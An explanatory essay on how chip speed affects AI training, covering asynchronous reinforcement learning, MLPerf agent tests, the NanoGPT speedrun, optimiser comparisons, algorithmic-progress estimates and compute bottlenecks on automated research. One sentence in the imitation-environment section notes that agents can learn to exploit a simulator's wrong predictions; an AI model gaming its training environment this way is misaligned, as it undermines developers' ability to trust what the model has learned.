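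Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on an 8-billion-parameter model. In the older one, the model writes a large batch of rollouts, which the training chips use for several adjustments in a row. In the newer one, called PipelineRL, the chips that write rollouts switch to each new version of the model immediately, even in the middle of a rollout. Both methods reached a similar pass rate, but PipelineRL needed much less compute because the chips spent less time idle. It worked best when the training chips could get at most eight steps ahead of the chips writing rollouts. PipelineRL's developers had earlier reported that it learned about twice as fast as conventional methods.

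In the one-hour example, a limit of eight steps would allow eight adjustments an hour instead of one, so the thousand steps would take 125 hours, or about five days. The developer would need about eight times as many chips to produce rollouts that quickly, since the total work stays the same. So adding chips shortens asynchronous training until the rollouts become too outdated.

The eight-step limit may not hold for agents. Khatri and colleagues tested it on maths problems with at most about 16,000 tokens each and left agents to future work.

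Asynchronous training can also reduce quality in a way that is easy to miss. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train on them run different software with slightly different rounding, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the correction for outdated rollouts. In one experiment, using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated final pass rate from 52% to 61%. After Khatri and colleagues improved the rest of their method, the fix made little difference to the same model but still helped a larger one.

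### Faster chips for running models

Nvidia's Rubin chips doubled training speed on the DeepSeek-V3 pretraining test, but Nvidia reports that they were only 1.4 times as fast as the previous generation on a reinforcement learning test with 64 chips. If that speedup applied to the whole hour in the example, training that waits for each batch would take 30 days instead of 42.

Nvidia also claims a much larger improvement. Koparkar reports that Rubin does more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation. These results are preliminary and MLCommons has not yet confirmed them, according to *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article on the Russian news site ServerNews. The comparison is at the same response speed, so a developer could run ten times as many rollouts on the same electricity, but each would take just as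 long as before.

The same caution applies to the growth in the world's capacity to run agents, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales and an index of how well chips run models. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Raw compute is a poor guide to this capacity partly because agents read far more than they write. Epoch AI assumes in its modelling that an agent may read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it produces.

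This growth allows more rollouts and bigger batches in reinforcement learning, and it makes asynchronous training more practical. But developers also need the capacity to serve customers, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

### The first industry test of agent training

In November 2026, MLPerf version 6.1 added a test of reinforcement learning for agents. For the test, companies train Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, until it solves 69% of a set of coding tasks.

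| Company | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 256 GB200 | 22.78 | 97 |
| Google | 640 Ironwood | 18.02 | 192 |
| Nvidia | 1,024 Rubin | 10.44 | 178 |

The first time comes from CoreWeave and the second from Google. IT之家 identifies the model that Google trained. The Nvidia time may be inaccurate because it comes from an AI-generated summary on the company's website.

Google's training chips spent less than 3% of the time waiting, because the model wrote code and learned from it at the same time. Asynchronous training can evidently keep the training chips busy, at least on tasks of this length. The 3% figure excludes idle time on the chips used to write the code. Google's model reached 76.5%, well above the target, so Google may have trained it for longer than necessary.

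Nvidia's cluster had four times as many chips as CoreWeave's, and newer ones, but was only 2.2 times as fast. In pretraining, by contrast, going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin chips made the DeepSeek-V3 test almost four times as fast. The comparison between companies is rough because they used different software. Still, we would expect extra chips to help less if part of the time is spent waiting for rollouts that more chips can't shorten.

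The test can't show what happens with long tasks, because no rollout can last longer than the test. Nvidia's whole run was shorter than Beam's median rollout of 12 minutes.

### Shorter tasks and imitation environments

Developers can also shorten the rollouts. When a solution got too long, Khatri and colleagues' software inserted a message that time was up, which made the model answer. This keeps a few very long attempts from delaying the rest. But when the researchers raised the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model ended up with a higher pass rate, although it learned more slowly at first.

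Another option is to start with easier tasks and work up to harder ones. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only failures, and for a one-hour task each of those groups wastes 16 hours of rollouts. At a success rate of 30%, fewer than one group in 200 is wasted. Splitting the hour-long task into six ten-minute stages, each with its own test, would help in a similar way and produce a score every ten minutes. But someone has to write the tests, and an agent can pass all of them without producing a program that works as a whole.

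In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach language models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Faster chips do little to speed up the work of designing these environments.

A language model can also stand in for the environment. DreamGym, a research system from 2025, uses a model to predict the result of each action, such as which page would appear when the agent clicks a link. The DreamGym paper reports that on some tasks, agents that practised only on these predictions did as well as those that practised in the real environment. As with learned simulators in robotics, the agent can learn to exploit wrong predictions. The approach also saves time only when the model is faster than the real environment. That makes it a good fit for slow websites but a poor one for a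 large program's tests, because predicting their results correctly may be harder than running them.

### Ceilings and efficiency

How much all this practice improves a model is a separate question from how quickly it happens. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on it and fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before that training. A is the ceiling that R would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

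Their best method, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61% on maths problems held back from training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. In another fit, B was about 2, which gives these results:

| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98.5% |

Doubling chip speed helps a lot in the middle of this curve, where it takes a run of the same length from 50% of the possible gain to 80%. Further along the curve, it takes the run from 94% to 98.5%, and after that the developer has to raise the ceiling to make much progress.

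Many popular tricks, such as different ways of averaging over rollouts, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling. Larger batches, longer rollouts and a larger model raised the ceiling. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. All three changes take more computation per step, so a developer who uses faster chips to raise the ceiling gives up some of the time saved.

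It isn't clear how often developers reach the ceiling in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it appears only late in training, after far more compute than most developers with limited resources can use. Before that, a simpler formula works, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This formula and the one with a ceiling both fitted the paper's data almost perfectly. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, but predictions for coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do, were less reliable. This supports Khatri and colleagues' claim that returns are predictable over small increases in compute, but the location of the ceiling remains uncertain.

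### Ten thousand times the compute

Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in October 2025 from charts OpenAI released for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the training compute. Letting the model think for longer achieved the same rise with about 100 times the compute per answer. In a later chart that included o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which roughly matches the estimate.

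This can be consistent with the ScaleRL curve, in which a run goes from 20% to 80% with four times the compute, because the percentages measure different things. ScaleRL's are shares of the gain available to one model with one set of training problems, while Ord's are scores on a fixed competition across successive models. A model can approach its own ceiling quickly even if the ceiling rises slowly from one model to the next and takes a lot of compute to raise. Ord's estimate is still rough. He had to infer the scale because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the original chart's axes, and o3 may also have benefited from better methods.

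His argument about cost depends less on the exact number. Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it started from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by only about 1.3, a second by 3.5, and a third by about eight.

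Ord inferred that the cheap gains were nearly over and expected compute to bring less progress from then on. He seems to have been right about the cost. If Beam's chip time is a fair guide, ten times as much reinforcement learning would make its training about seven times as expensive. METR's time horizons show no such slowdown in progress up to May 2026, though they don't separate reinforcement learning from other causes.

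### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress

In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), Patel asked what the people who had expected a slowdown had missed. They had argued that as tasks get longer, each unit of compute produces less to learn from, because an agent has to do days of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. They had also argued that developers could not immediately repeat the enormous increase in reinforcement learning compute between GPT-4 and o3.

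The blogger Sean Goedecke suggests in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that developers have become far better at using their compute, mostly by fixing mistakes. He repeats a story that GPT-4's training originally added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the job. The story is second-hand, but Khatri and colleagues' experiment with 32-bit arithmetic shows that fixing a single numerical problem can raise performance considerably. But developers can fix each mistake only once, so this explains a few years of fast progress better than a permanent trend.

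Goedecke also doubts that anyone can tell whether progress has slowed, because people easily notice when a model is less intelligent than they are but struggle to compare models about as capable as themselves. This is a good reason to distrust impressions, but it doesn't explain METR's results, which depend on whether models complete tasks. However, those tasks are now too short to measure the newest models well.

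Goedecke suggests that ability depends on more than intelligence. In one well-known study, models failed long versions of a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Goedecke thinks the models recognized that the solution would take hundreds of steps and didn't attempt it. Practice on long tasks may have taught later models to keep going, and a modest amount of it might be enough to improve their results a lot without a large increase in compute. He calls this a pet theory.

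Rollouts can also be shorter than the argument about long tasks implies, because models usually work faster than people. A model five times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours. Developers can also train on shorter tasks, if the skills carry over, and run many rollouts at once. And they can start with a better pretrained model, which succeeds more often and so learns more from each batch.

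These explanations are more convincing together than separately, but they may not hold for much longer tasks. With a limit of eight steps, a thousand training steps on three-day rollouts would take more than a year, no matter how many chips the developer had.

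## Whether small, quick experiments can replace large ones

A developer whose training runs take months can test only a few ideas a year at full scale, so it first tests most ideas on small models. In the 29 days of the example run, a single machine could complete about 4,200 ten-minute trials, or 8,400 with chips twice as fast. If such trials reliably predict what works at full scale, faster chips lead to many more discoveries. If they don't, researchers can learn only from large runs, which will always be few.

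### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition started by the programmer Keller Jordan, shows how much people can achieve with very short runs. Competitors try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 on new text as quickly as possible, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was a 45-minute run from May 2024, according to a copy of the competition's page on Ecosyste.ms. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* follows the record through 2025, and a post by Wang (2026) gives the latest time.

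| Date | Time to reach the target | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | 35 |

The original run took 90 minutes on eight of the older A100 chips, so a new generation of chips halved the time. Better methods then made training 15 times as fast on the same chips in about eight months. Progress slowed after that, and training became another 2.3 times as fast over the next 17 months.

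Each record also shortened the next experiment. One machine can do 32 runs a day at 45 minutes each, or more than 1,100 at 77 seconds each.

The competition measures time, so the speed-up in the table reflects more than gains in algorithmic efficiency. Some changes, such as a new way to represent the position of each token, help the model learn more from each operation. Others, such as 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer, mainly let the chips perform operations faster. Competitors also tune everything to one small model and one target, so some of the gains may not carry over to other models or targets.

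Such short runs suit AI systems that experiment on their own. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, had AI agents make about 10,000 speedrun attempts. The agents were very good at trying settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. According to Wang, a company that uses AI to improve AI set the June 2026 record, cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

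### From a small model to a trillion parameters

The speedrun's most influential product is Muon, an optimiser that Jordan, Jin and colleagues released as free software (*Muon*, 2024). An optimiser is the rule for using each gradient to adjust the model's parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, scaling the adjustment according to the size of that parameter's recent gradients.

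Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix G, which mathematicians can always break down as

G = U × Σ × Vᵀ

U and V describe a set of independent directions in which the layer could change, and Σ lists how strongly the gradient points in each one. Muon drops Σ and adjusts the layer by

change in parameters = −η × U × Vᵀ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. If the gradient is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, Muon still moves equally far in both, so the model also learns from weak but useful signals. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates their product with a few matrix multiplications, which accelerators do quickly.

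Muon improved the record in the speedrun, which uses 124-million-parameter models, by a factor of 1.35. Jordan and colleagues report that it uses data over 30% more efficiently and adds very little time to each step. In early 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon was twice as efficient as AdamW on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. That July, less than a year after Muon's speedrun record, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which it had trained with a variant called MuonClip. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun models.

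This is the best single piece of evidence that quick trials can find methods that work at full scale. It doesn't show how much compute Muon saved in the trillion-parameter run, because measuring that would require a second run of the same size with AdamW.

### Gains that shrink as models grow

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested how well such gains hold up. They compared AdamW with ten newer optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the usual 20 training tokens per parameter. For each optimiser, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss. A speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW would have needed 1.4 times as many tokens.

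Earlier papers had often claimed that their optimisers were twice as fast, but Wen and colleagues found that many of these papers had used a badly tuned version of AdamW for comparison. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

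The advantage also shrank as models got larger. The best optimisers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the average score on ten benchmarks was 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

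If each step takes the same amount of time, a speed-up of 2 saves about two weeks of the 29-day run, a speed-up of 1.4 saves eight days, and a speed-up of 1.1 saves less than three.

Small trials can mislead in other ways too. Muon was the best optimiser at the usual amount of text, but others overtook it when the models trained on at least eight times as much, as many commercial models do. Some optimisers were ahead halfway through a run but behind at the end, so a researcher who stops a trial early to save time could pick the wrong one. A separate team ranked two other optimisers above Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to that team's smaller batches. A researcher with only a few chips would naturally use small batches and might reject a method that works better on a large cluster.

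In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that new optimisers' advantage over AdamW has to shrink as models grow. The best learning rate changes with model size, and it changes differently for each optimiser. Keeping the small model's settings, or scaling them by the wrong rule, therefore handicaps the new optimiser more as the model grows. Qiu and colleagues worked out how to scale the learning rate with the network's width and depth, and made weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

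It isn't clear which team is right about larger models. Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings for size, by extrapolating from smaller models. But they checked the extrapolated settings with a full search only for AdamW, so their largest Muon models may have been less well tuned. These comparisons are also very sensitive to small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues calculate that, with a scaling exponent as low as 0.05, a 2% difference in loss can look like a 40% difference in compute. Moonshot's choice of Muon for Kimi K2 suggests that Muon's advantage doesn't disappear at 7 billion parameters, although a company's choice is weaker evidence than a published comparison.

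Both results mean that one small trial isn't enough. Researchers need trials at several sizes and a rule for changing the settings between them, which is why companies like Reflection AI use a ladder of models. The largest models in the ladder take a lot of compute. Reflection AI's largest test models had about a quarter as many active parameters as Beam. If trained on a quarter as much text, each would take about 7% of the final run's compute, so 15 such trials would use as much compute as the final run.

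### Gains that grow with scale

A small trial can also make a method look less useful than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had compared hundreds of published models and estimated a 22,000-fold total gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to reproduce that gain by experiment.

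The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a modern system with an older version. They used a model with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 after each change.

| Newer method | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculations instead of after | 1.87 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 times |
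| A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside a layer) | 1.17 times |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05 times |

The gains didn't multiply as researchers usually assume. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, they expected the model to need about 3.5 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't fit it. Combining the results of separate small trials can therefore greatly exaggerate the total gain. Even with other papers' estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

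Next, they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether any gains grew with scale. They compared a modern Transformer, a Transformer with the older parts, and an LSTM, which most language models used before the Transformer. They fitted a scaling law for the reducible error of each architecture.

The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the later refinements save about the same share of compute at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind. Setting the errors of two networks equal gives the Transformer's advantage as

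compute saved = constant × C^(1 − a_old ÷ a_new)

where C is the compute that the older network uses. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.089, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.8. A sixfold advantage in the experiments grows to roughly 350 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the compute level for 2023.

Their other scale-dependent change is the balance between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that the amount of text should grow just as fast. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the newer advice saves, which gives these results:

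| Training compute | Compute saved by the newer advice |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | None |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 46 times |

The larger numbers are rough because the formula uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, which contained a mistake, but the pattern matters more than the exact values. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes just under an hour on the speedrun's machine at 40% utilisation, and a researcher who compared the two recipes with runs of that size would have found no difference.

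Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it: the switch to the Transformer (72%) and the new balance between model size and training text (about 16%). All the other improvements they included, such as mixture-of-experts models, together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

These numbers are extrapolated from models that train in minutes or hours to runs with at least 100,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, compared with 6,930 in the paper's abstract. Researchers have also spent far more effort on learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the gap. The finding that a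 few changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because the two changes still did so in all the paper's sensitivity tests.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make the best methods harder to discover as well as to benefit from, because a method that works very well at large scale may look modest or even harmful at small scale. Their own experiments partly answer this concern, since they measured the difference between the Transformer and the LSTM on eight of Nvidia's old V100 chips, with about 12 hours for each series of models. Hoffmann and colleagues also found the better balance between model size and training data using models much smaller than the largest of the time. Small experiments can reveal a gain that depends on scale if researchers compare performance across several model sizes. But someone has to suspect that the trend is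 worth measuring, and estimates of the gain at large scale remain very uncertain until a large run confirms them.

### How fast methods improve

If gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several published estimates, including those by Ho and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues, and Ho (2026).

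| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pretraining | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All of training | 3.5 times |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10 times |

Over three years, the lowest rate would cut the compute needed for a fixed result to less than a third, and the highest to a thousandth.

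Researchers disagree partly about what to count. Pretraining estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining, which have improved a great deal since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth ten times as much pretraining compute, although those models cost more to run. The period a study covers also matters, because one that ends in 2023 misses this change.

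The estimates also depend on the method. Ho and colleagues inferred progress from the published results of many models, but the developers with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the total gain ten times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by running controlled experiments, but they can miss improvements they didn't test. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a long tail of small inventions could explain why their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues'.

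The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which models are used for comparison. A hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built in the same way, would gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. The same series would show no gain relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a constant factor of two. Some measured algorithmic progress therefore comes from larger training runs rather than new inventions, and it would slow down if compute grew more slowly.

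In the model behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons, compute improves methods because researchers use it to run experiments. Gundlach and colleagues argue that it also makes existing methods more valuable by allowing larger runs, which gives faster chips another way to contribute.

The low estimate for small models may understate what people can achieve when they try. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. The speedrun's time fell even faster. These figures measure time, include years after 2023 and come from unusually intense work on one target, so they don't directly contradict the experiments. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that methods for small models barely improve.

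### The compute behind known inventions

Another way to judge small experiments is by how much compute researchers used to develop the innovations in today's models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need many chips at once but hardly any total compute. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of total compute. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to test them.

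The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The speedrun's machine could repeat them all in about three and a half hours at 40% utilisation. The Transformer had by far the largest scale-dependent gain in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, yet discovering it took little compute. Its inventors could see good results long before anyone could measure how much compute it would save in a large run.

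Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that only very strict caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps might slow progress even less than this suggests, because researchers could run their chips for longer or design experiments that need less compute.

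However, the list has a serious selection problem because it includes only inventions that succeeded and ended up in large models. If ten other ideas failed for each one that worked, and each took as much compute, then finding each invention took 11 times the estimated compute. Papers also leave out many preliminary experiments, and a method's first paper often doesn't include the later, larger runs that persuaded developers to trust it. For instance, Muon's original speedrun results required far less compute than Moonshot's tests. Barnett acknowledges these gaps and calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used.

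The selection is an even bigger problem for judging whether small trials are reliable. A list of successful methods leaves out those that did very well on small models but failed on large ones, so it makes small trials look more reliable than they are. It also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the most compute for experiments and may rely more on large experiments.

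Counting inventions also gives the same weight to the Transformer and to a change that saves 5%. If a cap had blocked only the few most valuable inventions, much of the progress would have been lost even though most of the listed inventions would have survived. Barnett suggests that future work combine the compute used to develop each invention with the size of its gain.

Experiments are getting larger. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. If both trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the example run. Better chips have covered only part of this growth, and developers have spent more to cover the rest. Researchers may simply use more compute because they have it, or they may be running out of ideas that a small trial can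 test. Barnett's data don't show which.

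## Whether faster experiments speed up research as a whole

If chips become twice as fast, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments, but it won't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast, because it may run short of good ideas or of people to interpret the results. How much faster research becomes depends on how well computing can make up for a shortage of researchers. How well each can replace the other also determines how much AI systems that do research could achieve without more chips.

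### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The total comes from investor documents that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed they were spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. For GPT-4.5's final run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give roughly $400 million for that model alone.

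Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

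The MiniMax share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which could be from $5 million to $51 million. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

The rest of the money pays for trials of new ideas, generating training data, and models that companies never release. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that takes 10% of the money does about 18% of the arithmetic.

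Even so, a chip twice as fast would mostly speed up experiments. At equal utilisation, a company that spends nine times as much on other research as on its final training run could do nine trials of that size, or 900 at a hundredth of the size.

### Two inputs to research

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons assumed that only experiment compute limits the search for better methods. A more general version replaces experiment compute with research effort, F, which also depends on labour:

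growth rate of A = k × F^λ ÷ A^β

F = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, and k, λ and β are constants. L is labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The two halves give compute and labour equal weight, which is a simplification. The number ρ determines how well one can replace the other. Economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution:

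σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much research can be done, however much there is of the other. When σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road.

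The table shows how many times research effort grows when a laboratory multiplies one input and keeps the other fixed.

| Elasticity | 2 times the input | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling chip speed raises research effort by about 40%, or by more if compute has the larger weight. The elasticity hardly affects this result unless it is close to zero. The rows differ greatly only when one input grows a hundredfold or more, as labour might if AI systems took over research.

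### Substitutes or complements

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between 2014 and 2024. They fitted

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought a great deal more of it per person. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

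Then they changed what counts as an input. As models grow, a trial that says anything useful about the largest model may have to grow too. Their second version therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x accounts for extrapolation from small trials to full-size ones. If researchers can trust trials at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

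Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 900 trials, each a hundredth the size of its final training run, and then gets chips that are twice as fast. In the first version, its research compute doubles and research effort rises by 47%. In the second, the result depends on whether the laboratory enlarges the final run. If it doubles the size of that run, the trials also double in size, so it still has enough compute for only 900. The next model benefits from more training compute, but research is no faster. If the laboratory keeps the final run the same size, it can do 1,800 trials, but with an elasticity of zero it needs twice as many researchers to benefit from them.

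Neither estimate deserves much confidence. If the first were right, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the elasticity, but it changed enormously. The second relies on a very rough measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data by assumption. If the true ratio were nine, as Epoch AI's split suggests, that wouldn't matter as long as it never changed. But they warn that if it did change, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

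### Automated research on a fixed number of chips

The elasticity matters most if AI systems can do everything that human researchers do. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find even better algorithms. If this loop kept accelerating progress without new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu worked out when AI progress can accelerate. If compute and labour are substitutes, λ has to be larger than β, meaning that extra research effort has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If compute and labour are complements, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, so progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible.

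Epoch AI has argued that complementarity would stop such an explosion early, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At about that value, an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research, and that the maximum speedup is probably much higher.

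Davidson's objection to the extrapolation is convincing. Economists typically measure the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while the scenario multiplies labour by thousands or more. Those studies also compare only numbers of workers, but AI researchers might think faster or better too. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

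He also argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. When training becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many trials at a given level of model ability.

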